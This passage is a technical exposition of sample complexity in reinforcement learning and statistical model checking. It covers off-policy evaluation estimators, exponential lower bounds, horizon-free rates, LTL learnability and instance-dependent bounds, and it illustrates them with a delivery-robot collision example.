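Trajectory importance sampling averages w times the outcome over the log, which gives an unbiased estimate of the new controller's value. Peshkin and Mukherjee show in *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* that the transition probabilities cancel even when the controller sees only part of the state. Importance sampling for rare failures needed the original transition probabilities because it altered the system, whereas here only the choice of actions differs. The analyst must still know μ, and μ must give a positive probability to every action that π might take.

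This is difficult because w is a product with one factor per step. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. The old controller chose at random with equal probability, and the new one is deterministic. A logged run matches the new controller only if all 20 choices agree, which happens on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. Matching runs get weight 1,048,576 and all others get weight 0. To collect 18,445 matching runs, the analyst needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ logged runs.

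Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted outcomes would require even more runs, about 2 × 10¹⁶, because the outcomes range from 0 to 2²⁰ and the required number of runs grows with the square of the range. Discarding the runs that don't match and using the collision rate among the rest works better here. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs, does this in the example.

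With a log of 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that none match the new controller's actions. The estimated collision probability is then 0, and so is the width of a normal confidence interval, so the analyst might certify the controller even though the log contains almost no information about it.

A new controller is much easier to evaluate when it is similar to the old one. If the old controller had taken the new one's action 90% of the time at each step, about one run in eight would match the new controller throughout, and 152,000 logged runs would be enough. Logged data can even be more useful than runs of the new controller. Suppose the new controller passes a doorway fast only 1% of the time, and only fast passages can cause a collision, with probability 0.05. A log with equal numbers of fast and slow passages needs about one-fiftieth as many runs for the same precision, because it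 contains far more collisions.

### The doubly robust estimator and its limit

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise by combining the weights with a fitted model. For a single decision, let Q̂(s, a) be the model's predicted reward for action a, and V̂(s) its prediction for the new controller. Their estimate from one logged decision is

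V̂(s) + [π(a | s)/μ(a | s)] × (r − Q̂(s, a)).

Suppose the new controller's action always earns 1, the model predicts 0.9, and the controller that produced the log took that action half the time. Plain importance sampling gives 2 for logged decisions that match the new controller's and 0 for the others. The doubly robust estimate gives 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 for matching decisions and 0.9 for the others. Both methods average 1, but the doubly robust spread is a tenth as large. For longer runs, the doubly robust method applies the same correction at each step, working backwards from the last.

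The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the model and the new controller don't depend on the runs used for the correction. Anyone training the new controller on the log has to hold back some runs for the correction. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the method to the whole distribution of returns, which is useful for certifying the average loss in the worst runs.

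Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on several simulated tasks, including Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The log contained 5,000 runs by a controller that chose at random among three actions. The estimator was more accurate than importance sampling at all four levels of similarity they tested between the controllers. They then used the estimator to decide whether to replace the old controller, but relied on normal approximations because strict confidence intervals are usually too wide in practice. Their results are therefore good evidence that the estimator helps in choosing between controllers, but weaker evidence that it can certify one.

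No unbiased method can remove all the noise. Jiang and Li prove this for tree-like systems, where every different history leads to a different state. They assume that rewards come only at the end and that there is no discount. With n logged runs, every unbiased estimator has a variance of at least

(1/n) × Σ E[ wₜ² × Var(V(sₜ₊₁) | the run up to action aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, …, H,

where wₜ is the product of the first t action ratios, w₀ = 1, and V is the new controller's value. The expectation is over logged runs. With a perfect value function, the doubly robust estimator attains this bound.

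In the 20-step example, wₜ is 2ᵗ with probability 2⁻ᵗ and otherwise 0, so the average of wₜ² is 2ᵗ. Suppose the new controller's collision probability is 0.05 and only the outcome of the last action decides whether a collision occurs. The variance is then at least 2²⁰ × 0.0475/n. A standard error of 0.005, or a margin of about 0.01 at 95% confidence, takes 2 billion logs, compared with 1,900 runs of the new controller. If the outcome of the first action decides whether a collision occurs, the factor of 2²⁰ becomes 2 and 3,800 logs can be enough. The number of logs needed therefore depends on how many of the new controller's choices a log must match before the uncertainty about a collision is resolved.

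The theorem doesn't cover biased estimators, which can have much smaller variance. A fitted model often gives such an estimate, but Jiang and Li point out that its bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

### When different runs reach the same state

In many systems, different histories lead to the same state, so the analyst can combine pieces of different runs. Suppose the robot passes 20 doorways in a row and chooses a speed at each one. A collision ends the run. Otherwise, the robot continues to the next doorway, whichever speed it chose. The robot goes slowly at all 20 doorways in only one complete log in a million, but it goes slowly at any particular doorway in nearly half the logs. The analyst can therefore estimate the risk of each slow passage separately and combine the 20 estimates.

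Marginalized importance sampling does this by replacing the product of action ratios with a single ratio for each step,

dₜ(s, a) / mₜ(s, a),

where dₜ(s, a) is the probability that the new controller is in state s and takes action a at step t, and mₜ(s, a) is the same probability for the logging policy. The analyst starts from the observed start states and estimates dₜ one step at a time, using the observed frequencies of next states after the new controller's actions.

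For a finite table of states, this is the same as plug-in evaluation. The estimate of mₜ(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log at step t, divided by the number of runs. When the analyst adds up the weighted rewards, that count cancels, leaving the estimated dₜ(s, a) times the average observed reward for each pair. An empirical model gives the same sum.

Jiang and Li's variance bound also has a version for states that recur. It replaces the squared products with

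(1/n) × Σ [dₜ(s, a)²/mₜ(s, a)] × Var(V(s′) | s, a), summed over steps, states and actions.

Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) report in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the plug-in estimator matches it up to terms that shrink faster as n grows.

With a collision probability of 0.0025 for a slow passage and 0.005 for a fast one, the new controller collides in 4.9% of runs. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 200 million logs with step-by-step importance sampling, which weights each collision by the choices made up to that point. The plug-in estimator takes about 3,800 logs, twice the number of direct runs of the new controller needed for the same standard error.

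The ratio dₜ/mₜ measures coverage, which matters only in the places that the new controller visits. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, makes this point when comparing evaluation with optimisation, noting that evaluation can succeed even when the data are too poor for finding a good policy.

Simpler bounds don't show this advantage. Yin and colleagues give a rate of H²/(d_m ε²) runs for one policy, where d_m is the smallest positive visit probability in the log. In the running example with H = 10, that is 10⁸ runs even if logging is perfectly uniform. But if the new controller also spreads its visits uniformly over the states, the sum of dₜ²/mₜ at each step is only 10, so the log needs roughly ten times as many runs as direct simulation.

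### A combination lock

Sharing states doesn't always help. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) construct a system that works like a combination lock. At each state in a chain, one action leads to the next state and the others lead to a dead end. The correct action is always the one the logging policy is least likely to take. Only a run that takes the correct action at every state receives a reward, which is noisy and has a mean of either 2ε or −2ε.

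With two actions and 20 steps, the lock has only 21 states. The log still contains the final reward at most once in 2²⁰ runs on average, and nothing else in the log depends on its sign. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof shows that even with 21 million runs, every method fails with probability at least δ on one of the two versions. In general, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of

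A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

runs. This holds for any logging policy chosen without knowledge of the system, and choosing actions uniformly at random is the best such policy in the worst case. Starting from a good controller doesn't help either. The exponential bound remains even if the logging policy is already within 2ε of the best.

Xiao and colleagues prove their theorem only for finding a policy. They mention that Li and co-workers claimed in 2015, without a formal proof, that evaluating a policy can also need exponentially many runs. The lock example shows this. If the new controller enters the correct combination, its value is 0.2 in one version and −0.2 in the other, so an estimate within 0.1 would be enough to tell which version produced the log.

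The theorem doesn't settle many practical cases. Under uniform logging, Xiao and colleagues show that dₜ/mₜ is at most A^min(t+1, S), counting steps from 0, so a small system limits the ratio however long the run is. This bound is 16 for the four-state delivery robot with two actions, but the robot's ratio can't exceed 2 because it has a real choice only at the doorway. The theorem also doesn't apply when the analyst can choose where to sample. In the lock, 68 samples taken directly at the last step would distinguish the two versions with 95% confidence if the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

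### Assuming that values are linear

A log from a large system misses most states, so analysts try to generalise from the ones it contains. They often assume that each value is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and distance from a wall, so they only have to estimate d weights. When the controller makes only one decision, this works well if the logged features vary in every direction.

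Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that evaluating a policy from logged data to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. This holds even when the values of every policy are linear in the features and the log covers the features as evenly as possible.

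Their hard system has H levels, each with d/2 ordinary states and one special state. The log includes only the ordinary states. The special state's features are the sum of the features for one action in each ordinary state, divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is √(d/2) times the ordinary states' value for that action. The same action leads from the ordinary states to the special state on the next level. An error at the last level therefore grows by a factor of √(d/2) at every level back to the first.

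With d = 20 and H = 10, the system has 110 states and two actions. Each logged reward at the last level is 1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or 0.00001. The new controller starts in the first special state, and its value is 0 if that mean is 0 and 1 if it is 0.00001. Distinguishing the two means takes on the order of 10¹⁰ samples.

The log covers every feature but never visits the states that matter. Xiao and colleagues point out that sampling all states and actions evenly would make the same systems easy. Wang and colleagues also show that the analyst can avoid exponential growth if the log is close enough to the new controller's behaviour, or if the Bellman update of any linear function is also linear. The second condition is much stronger than requiring only that the values be linear, and the hard system violates it.

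More recent work measures when the errors grow. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse a standard method called LSTDQ, which solves a system of linear equations for the feature weights. Their bound on the error is

(V_max/(1−γ)) × √(C log(1/δ)/n),

up to a constant and terms that shrink faster, where V_max is the largest possible value. The coverage parameter C follows the new controller's starting features through the transitions that the method fits to the log. In the lock-free system of Wang and colleagues, those fitted features grow by √(d/2) at each level, so the analogous parameter grows exponentially.

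The dimension d doesn't appear separately in this bound because the analyst needs the weights to be accurate in only one direction. It would generally reappear in a guarantee for every starting feature vector. The difference between these guarantees resembles the difference between estimating one value and learning a whole row of the transition model. The theorem also requires n to exceed some threshold, so the formula alone can't certify a controller from a small log.

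How the data were recorded can also matter. In its survey of offline learning, *A Tutorial* (2025) lists a case where values are linear and the data cover every policy. Learning a good policy in this case is impossible in general, but possible when a policy generated the data. Hidden states make the problem harder. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies systems where the analyst sees only observations. It separates coverage of the actions from whether the recorded histories cover the hidden states and whether later observations can tell those states apart.

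### Certificates when coverage is missing

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests using confidence intervals from logs to decide whether to deploy a controller. This is sensible only if the interval accounts for what the log doesn't contain. The log from the robot that always went fast has no data on going slow, so without further assumptions, the only interval that is always valid for the slow controller's collision probability is 0 to 1.

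A learned model will usually give a narrower answer, but the extra precision comes from its assumptions. A neural network might predict that slow passages resemble fast ones. The plug-in method of Yin and colleagues assigns zero probability to every transition from an unvisited state-action pair, so it would estimate the slow controller's collision probability as exactly 0. This convention does little harm when coverage is good, but it is dangerous in a certificate.

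A safer method is to assume the worst wherever the log has no data. Suppose the new controller uses an untried action only in a side corridor. It takes only logged actions before that point, so the analyst can estimate from the logs that at most 3% of its runs would get there. If at most 6% of runs collide without using the untried action, the total collision probability is at most 9%, whatever the action does. That bound is enough to certify a limit of 10% but not 8%. An interval MDP gives the same kind of bound if the probabilities in unvisited rows can range from 0 to 1.

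A few new runs can then reduce the bound. If tests can start at the side corridor, 185 are enough to estimate the collision probability from there to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. Only 3% of runs reach the corridor, so an error of 0.1 there adds at most 0.003 to the error for the whole controller. Reaching an error of 0.003 with complete runs of the new controller would take about 205,000 runs. If tests must begin at the start state, collecting 185 visits to the corridor takes about 6,200 runs. The comparison assumes that the log is already large enough to estimate everything else accurately.

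When even a few tests are too dangerous, the analyst has to rely on a stronger assumption. For example, they might assume that going slowly through a doorway is never riskier than going fast, whatever happens afterwards. Logs of fast passages then give an upper limit on the slow controller's collision probability without any slow runs. But these logs can't test the assumption, so the certificate should state it alongside the limit.

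An owner who expects to change controllers can avoid some of this trouble by adding variety to the log in advance. If the old controller goes slowly in a random 10% of passages, about 184,000 passages will include 18,445 slow ones. This helps only if slow passages are safe enough to try, which is often what the certificate was meant to establish.

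## How the cost grows with the horizon

For a property with a time limit, direct simulation needs the same number of runs whatever the limit is. Each run scores 0 or 1, so 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. A higher limit can make the runs longer, so they produce at most 922,250 transition samples with a limit of 50 steps and at most 18.445 billion with a limit of a million. The real number can be much smaller because a run can stop once its outcome is certain. The fast delivery robot docks or collides after 2.4 steps on average, so its 18,445 runs take about 44,000 steps under either limit.

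Total rewards behave differently because their range grows with the horizon. If each step pays between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and H, and Hoeffding's formula gives:

| Steps per run (H) | Runs for an error of 0.1 | Transition samples | Runs for an error of 1% of the range | Transition samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,445 | 184,450 | 18,445 | 184,450 |
| 100 | 1.84 million | 184 million | 18,445 | 1.84 million |
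| 1,000 | 184 million | 184 billion | 18,445 | 18.4 million |

The number of transition samples needed grows like H³ in the horizon H if the allowed error is fixed, but only like H if the allowed error is a fixed share of the range of possible values. An analyst checking whether a battery lasts the whole trip usually wants the error to be a fixed share of that range.

### Converting the published rates

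Published rates for planning use different units, which account for most of the differences between their horizon exponents. Dividing the number of transition samples by H gives the number of runs. Dividing every reward by H, so that the total is at most 1, also divides the error by H, which removes another factor of H² from the rate.

With H = 1/(1−γ), the planning rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) equals H³SA/ε² transition samples, or H²SA/ε² runs of H steps each. If rewards are rescaled so that the total is at most 1, the rate becomes SA/ε² runs, with ε measured on the new scale. In the running example, an error of 0.1 on a scale of 10 becomes 0.01 on a scale of 1, so the rate is 10⁸ runs of 10 steps, or the same 10⁹ transition samples as before.

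| Target | Transition probabilities | Rate for rewards up to 1 per step | Runs for rewards up to 1/H per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| value of one policy from one start state | may change at each step | H²/ε² runs | 1/ε² |
| good policy, generative model | same at each step | H³SA/ε² transition samples | SA/ε² |
| good policy, runs from the start state | may change at each step | H³SA/ε² runs | HSA/ε² |
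| good policy for every reward | same at each step | H²S²A/ε² runs | S²A/ε² |
| good policy for every reward | may change at each step | H³S²A/ε² runs | HS²A/ε² |

These are worst-case rates for small ε, without constants and logarithms. After conversion, planning has a factor of H only when the transition probabilities can change from step to step, because there are then H tables to learn. (With logged data, the number of runs can grow exponentially with H, as the combination lock showed.)

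### Rewards that arrive all at once

The conversion doesn't cover a collision, which gives its whole reward of 1 in a single step. The total reward is still at most 1, but a theorem that allows a reward of 1 at every step has to cover totals up to H. The main term of such a bound is H²SA/ε² runs, which is a million times SA/ε² when the limit is 1,000 steps. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) removed H from the main term but not from the smaller terms. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that the number of runs must grow as a power of H even when the total reward is at most 1.

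*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this for systems whose transition probabilities are the same at every step. The number of runs its algorithm needs grows only as a power of log H. A policy may use a different rule at each step, so there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, and doubling H doubles the logarithm of that number. Wang and colleagues use a much shorter list of policies, which they build by rounding all transition probabilities and rewards to a fine grid and keeping one optimal policy for each resulting MDP. The true MDP is close to one of these, so the list contains a near-optimal policy. Longer runs need a finer grid, but doubling H adds only about S²A to the logarithm of the list's length.

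The algorithm can evaluate most of these policies without running them. For each state and action, it keeps a list of the next states observed, in order. To simulate a new policy, it takes the first unused entry from the matching list each time the policy acts. If the list for fast passages is "corridor, dock", the first simulated passage sends the robot back to the corridor and the second sends it to the dock. These simulated runs have exactly the right distribution as long as no list runs out. If a policy's simulations would run out of entries too often, the algorithm runs that policy on the real system. Such a policy visits some state and action more often than all the earlier ones did, which limits how many policies the algorithm has to run this way.

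Zhang, Ji and Du get a much better dependence on S and A in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020). Their algorithm plans with an empirical model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The proof refines the total-variance argument for the plug-in method. It bounds the total variance of the values along a run using the total variance of their squares, bounds that using the total variance of their fourth powers, and so on. Each total is at most of order H, but every round takes a square root, so the factor of H quickly shrinks to a constant and only powers of log H remain.

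Li, Wang and Yang (2021) removed the logarithms too, in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. With a generative model, they draw a number of samples proportional to H for each state and action. The error in each estimated probability is then about 1/√H, and a run can repeat it H times, so standard error bounds are useless. Their proof instead compares the probabilities of whole runs.

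Suppose a fair coin decides each of 10,000 steps, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.505. For a run with 5,000 heads, the model overestimates the probability of the heads by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹. But it underestimates the probability of the tails by a similar factor, so its probability for the whole run is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61, times the true one. With 100 times as many samples, a typical error would be 0.0005 and this ratio would be 0.995. That model would therefore give nearly the right probability to most runs, and hence nearly the right value to every policy.

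Without a generative model, the learner also has to reach every important state. Li and colleagues prove that if some policy visits a state-action pair often, then a policy that uses the same rule at every step visits that pair at least 1/exp(O(S log S)) times as often. The learner can therefore try all A^S such policies, and their number doesn't depend on the horizon H.

The bounds in the table assume a total reward of at most 1 and unchanging transition probabilities, and follow the description of earlier work by Li and colleagues. The last column uses S = 1,000, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, and omits constants and logarithms.

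| Result | Order of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| earlier bounds, main term | H²SA/ε² | 10⁸ × H² |
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴ log³H/ε³ | 10²⁵ |
| Zhang, Ji and Du | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) × powers of log H | 10⁹ |
| Li and colleagues, generative model | S⁶A⁴/ε³ | 10²⁸ |
| Li and colleagues, runs from the start state | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | 10⁴⁰¹⁰ if the exponent is S |

Of the four horizon-free results, only Zhang, Ji and Du's bound might be useful for a system of this size. When H is a million, log³H is about 2,600, while H² is 10¹². Li and colleagues settle how the number of runs depends on H, but say they didn't try to reduce the dependence on S, A or ε.

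"Horizon-free" describes the number of runs needed (or, with a generative model, the number of batches of H samples). The number of transition samples must still grow roughly in proportion to H, because an event with probability 1/H per step occurs in about 63% of runs, and observing it takes about H steps.

### A coin that may never show heads

Without a time limit, a run may never end, so a bound on the number of runs doesn't bound the amount of data. The data also may not be enough to determine the answer, as with the docked robot that might roll back into the corridor. The simplest example is tossing a coin until it shows heads. After a million tails, the probability of eventually seeing heads could still be 0, if the coin can't show heads, or 1, if each toss has a one-in-a-billion chance of heads.

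Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, extend this argument to choosing a policy. Imagine a robot with two buttons. At each press, one button opens the door to the dock with probability p, the other opens the door to a stairwell with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the right button gets the robot to the dock with probability 1. Until some door opens, though, the data give no hint which button is right, and a guess is wrong half the time. A learner that must succeed with probability 1−δ therefore needs at least

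N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. The learner doesn't know p, so no fixed number of samples is enough. A generative model doesn't help, because the learner can already press either button as often as it likes.

They prove that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is learnable if and only if it has a fixed deadline by which every run has either satisfied or violated it. "The robot stays in the corridor for 100 steps" is learnable because it has such a deadline. For any formula without one, there is a loop that a run can repeat any number of times and still have a continuation that reverses the verdict. For example, a robot that has circled the corridor a million times has satisfied "never enter the stairwell" so far, but could still enter it on the next lap. The proof puts an exit with probability p at the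 end of the loop.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published LTL learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A user who doesn't know p can't tell from these results when to stop sampling.

Discounting avoids the problem. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for the first 44 steps have discounted totals within 0.1 of each other, whatever happens next. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that an objective is learnable if every allowed error has such a cutoff, meaning a number of steps after which the rest of the run can't change the score by more than that error. "Eventually heads" has no such cutoff, because two runs can agree for any number of tosses and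 still score 0 and 1.

### Knowing which transitions exist

The simplest practical rule is to stop each run after a maximum number of steps and count undecided runs as failures. This can produce a large error that more runs will not correct. For example, the waiting robot turns left or right with probability 0.001 each per step, so it eventually turns left with probability 0.5. With a maximum of 100 steps, the estimate would be about 0.09.

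An analyst who knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, can use a graph search to find all states from which the target is unreachable. A run can stop as soon as it enters one of these states. In a finite Markov chain, every run eventually reaches either the target or one of these states, so each run gets a definite score. Hoeffding's formula then gives the same number of runs as for a time-limited property.

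The graph search has to cover the whole system, so computing time and memory still grow with the number of states. In *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*, Arora and Rao (2019) reduce this work by searching only from states that the runs visit. When a run enters a state from which fewer than k states are reachable, their program computes the exact probability that the property holds from there and stores it for later runs. They suggest k ≈ √S, or about 32 states in the running example. The exact calculation needs the transition probabilities as well as the graph, so the method can't be used on an unknown system.

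Other methods end each run with a small probability at every step. Choosing that probability safely requires information such as the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition table, which measures how slowly the chain settles. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) points out that computing this eigenvalue is as hard as solving the original problem.

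### Detecting that a run is trapped

Daca and colleagues need only a lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability. Their program watches each run for a set of states that it keeps revisiting. If this set had an exit, at least one of its states would lead out with probability p_min or more. Suppose the run has visited every state in the set k times without leaving. The probability of missing an existing exit that often is at most

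(1 − p_min)ᵏ.

With p_min = 0.01 and k = 500, this is less than 0.007.

A run may pass through many sets of states that look closed before it reaches one that is, and the program could stop too early at any of them. The program therefore halves its error allowance with each new set, starting at δ/2. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first set needs 757 visits to each state, and every later set needs 69 more visits per state than the one before.

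For reachability, a run stops when it reaches the target, so the only error is stopping a run that would have reached it later. This lowers the expected estimate by at most δ. The method also works for LTL formulas, where the set of states that the run can never leave determines whether it satisfies the formula, but errors can then raise or lower the estimate.

For the fast delivery robot, p_min is 0.05. With δ = 0.001, if the analyst doesn't know that the dock has no exit, the program has to observe a docked robot for about 150 steps before ending the run. The 18,445 runs then take nearly 3 million steps instead of 44,000.

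Daca and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks and on artificial chains designed to be difficult. They used a sequential test with an indifference region of 0.01 on either side of the threshold, error probabilities of 0.01 and a 15-minute time limit. "Exact" is PRISM's numerical method, which is given the whole chain.

| Model | States | Largest closed set | Runs | Average steps per run | Time | Exact |
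|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth protocol | over 569,000 | 1 | 243 | 1,391 | 5 s | timed out |
| eql, a protocol model | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1,071 | 1,401 | 31 s | timed out |
| artificial chain with small rings | 4,022 | 5 | 1,109 | 2,489 | 8 s | 1.2 s |
| artificial chain with large rings | 6,002 | 500 | 1,002 | 177,777 | 431 s | 1.2 s |
| slow artificial chain | 37 | 1 | 128 | 140,664 | 59 s | 2 s |
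| slow artificial chain | 39 | 1 | unfinished | unfinished | timed out | 2 s |

The number of runs has no clear relation to the number of states, as expected from the coin-toss argument. Their length depends on the structure of the chain, so a system with 39 states can be harder than one with a quadrillion. Knowing the graph doesn't always help. On the slow chain, a method that used the graph needed only 115 to 119 runs, but those runs averaged about 141,000 steps with 37 states, 537,000 with 39 and 2.2 million with 41.

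Random stopping was faster on some models. On a large communication protocol, for example, it took 16 seconds instead of 89. But with a stopping probability of 0.001 per step, it gave the wrong answer on the slow chain with 41 states.

In the worst case, the running-time bound of Daca and colleagues is exponential in the size of the largest closed set, because a run may need that long to visit every state in the set. A large set adds little running time if most runs reach the target first. In one grid world, the largest closed set had about 250,000 states, but runs rarely entered the closed sets that contained no target, and the test took 6 seconds. The program also has to store which states a run has visited recently, whereas simulation with a time limit can discard each state as soon as the run leaves it.

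### Recurrence time and LTL

A bound on how long the system takes to settle can replace the bound on its smallest transition probability. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi define the ε-recurrence time in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*. For a Markov chain, it is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−ε, a run of length T visits every state of some closed set at least twice. One can usually tell from the states a run has revisited by then where it will stay forever.

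If the analyst knows the recurrence time T, estimating the probability of an LTL formula in a Markov chain is almost as simple as estimating that of a time-limited one. Stopping each run at T adds an error of at most ε, and ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs keep the sampling error within another ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a total error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, the analyst needs 73,778 runs. The fast delivery robot has a recurrence time of about seven steps for ε = 0.005, so these runs take about half a million steps in total.

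Computing a limit on T from p_min and S gives a far larger number. The general bound of Perez and colleagues is

T ≤ 2S log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^S),

which is 7.7 million steps for the four-state robot. With 1,000 states and p_min = 0.01, it exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰. The recurrence time is therefore useful mainly when an engineer can bound it from knowledge of the system. The number of runs doesn't depend on S, but without that knowledge, the guaranteed stopping time can grow exponentially with S.

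Perez and colleagues' algorithm builds an empirical model and treats every state-action pair with too few samples as certain to succeed. The best policy in this optimistic model either performs well in the real system or leads to pairs that need more data. The algorithm runs this policy for T steps, updates the model and repeats until the policy can reach only well-sampled pairs within T steps. An LTL formula may require memory, for example of which of two rooms the robot visited last. The algorithm includes this memory in the state, so a complicated formula increases S.

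For an MDP, T is the longest recurrence time under any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With high probability, the algorithm's current policy is within 9ε of the best on all but about

S³AT³/ε⁴

steps, ignoring logarithms. For S = 1,000, A = 10, T = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 10²¹ steps. Part of the cost comes from the proof, which requires every entry of a row to be accurate to within ε/(ST). Limiting the L1 error of the whole row to about ε/T, as in the bounds for learning the whole table, would apparently save a factor of S.

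Their experiments also suggest that the bound is loose. In a grid world with four actions and 12 states, counting memory, the robot had to visit two places repeatedly while avoiding a trap. With T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. A chain of eight states usually needed far fewer samples than the formula requires.

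## Why some systems need far less data than the worst case

Worst-case formulas often give larger sample sizes than experiments turn out to need, because the system under test may be much easier than the hardest one in its class. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives 18,445 runs for estimating a failure rate p to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. That number is large enough even if p is one half, where outcomes vary most. If only 1% of runs fail, nearly every run has the same outcome, and the variance of a single outcome, σ² = p(1−p), is 0.0099 instead of 0.25.

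Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. If outcomes span a range of b, the average of n runs is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1−δ when

n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) × (σ² + bε/3) / ε².

This gives 977 runs for p = 0.01, about a nineteenth of Hoeffding's number, and 18,691 runs for p = ½, slightly more than Hoeffding's.

The same formula works for discounted totals. If the totals in the running example have a standard deviation of 1 on their scale from 0 to 10, Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of runs needed to evaluate one controller from 22,771 to 1,185.

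### When the variance is unknown

The figure of 977 applies only if the analyst knows the variance, which for a coin means knowing p. Otherwise, the analyst can use a pilot sample to get an upper limit on the variance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pilot runs fail. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on p is 0.0183, with a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the variance is at most 0.018. With the remaining 2.5% error probability, Bernstein's inequality requires about 1,870 fresh runs. The total of about 2,870 runs is roughly three times the number needed when the variance is known, but less than a sixth of the number Hoeffding's inequality requires.

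A pilot that misses a rare outcome can show zero variance, so putting its observed variance straight into the formula would be unsafe. The Wald interval is unsafe for the same reason.

Even if a controller always earns exactly 7, one run is never enough to certify its value, because other outcomes may exist that have not yet appeared. After 300 runs that all earn 7, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs do. The other 1% can shift the mean by at most 0.07, and cutting runs off at 66 steps adds at most 0.01 to the error. About 19,800 transition samples are therefore enough to certify the value to within 0.1, compared with 1.5 million from Hoeffding's formula. For such a controller, the number of samples needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

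### The local complexity of a policy

For the values at all S states, the variance that matters is that of the value at the next state. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, study the plug-in estimate for one fixed policy. Let σ(s) be the standard deviation of V at the next state after s. The local complexity of the policy is

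C = the largest entry of (I − γP)⁻¹σ.

The entry for a start state is the discounted sum of σ along a run. A state therefore contributes a lot only if runs visit it often and its possible next states have very different values.

With N samples per state and known rewards, the largest error in the estimated values is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most a constant times

γC√(L/N) + γ × span(V) × L/((1−γ)N),

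where L = log(8S/δ) and span(V) is the highest value minus the lowest. The theorem requires N to be at least a constant times γ²L/(1−γ)². For small ε the first term dominates, so N grows like (γC/ε)². The law of total variance keeps C to the order of 1/(1−γ)^1.5, which is 31.6 in the running example and gives back the worst-case rate of 100,000 samples per state.

As in the planning proof, the estimated values depend on the same samples as the estimated rows. Pananjady and Wainwright avoid an extra factor of S by replacing one estimated row at a time with the true row. The values computed after each replacement are independent of the samples used to estimate that row and differ little from the original estimates.

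In a deterministic system every σ(s) is zero, so C is zero too. One sample per state, or 1,000 in total, reveals the whole table and is enough to compute every value exactly. But the analyst can't tell from those samples that the system is deterministic. Even if all N samples from each state lead to the same next state, some state could still have another transition with probability up to about ln(S/δ)/N. Such a transition could change the expected next value by 10 times its probability, and the inverse and discount could multiply that change by 9. Certifying all the values to within 0.1 therefore takes about 8,900 samples per state, compared with 4.3 million using Hoeffding's inequality.

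### A family with adjustable difficulty

Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, use a two-state system whose difficulty they can adjust. The first state pays 1 per step and the system stays there with probability p = (4γ−1)/(3γ). Otherwise it moves to the second state for good, where each step pays

τ = 1 − (1−γ)^λ.

With λ = 0 the second state pays nothing, as in the worst-case lower bound for planning. As λ rises, the two rewards become more alike and the time of departure matters less. The first state is the only one with a random next state, so

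C = (1−τ)√(p(1−p)) / (1−γp)²,

which is of order (1/(1−γ))^(1.5−λ). The table gives (γC/ε)² for ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

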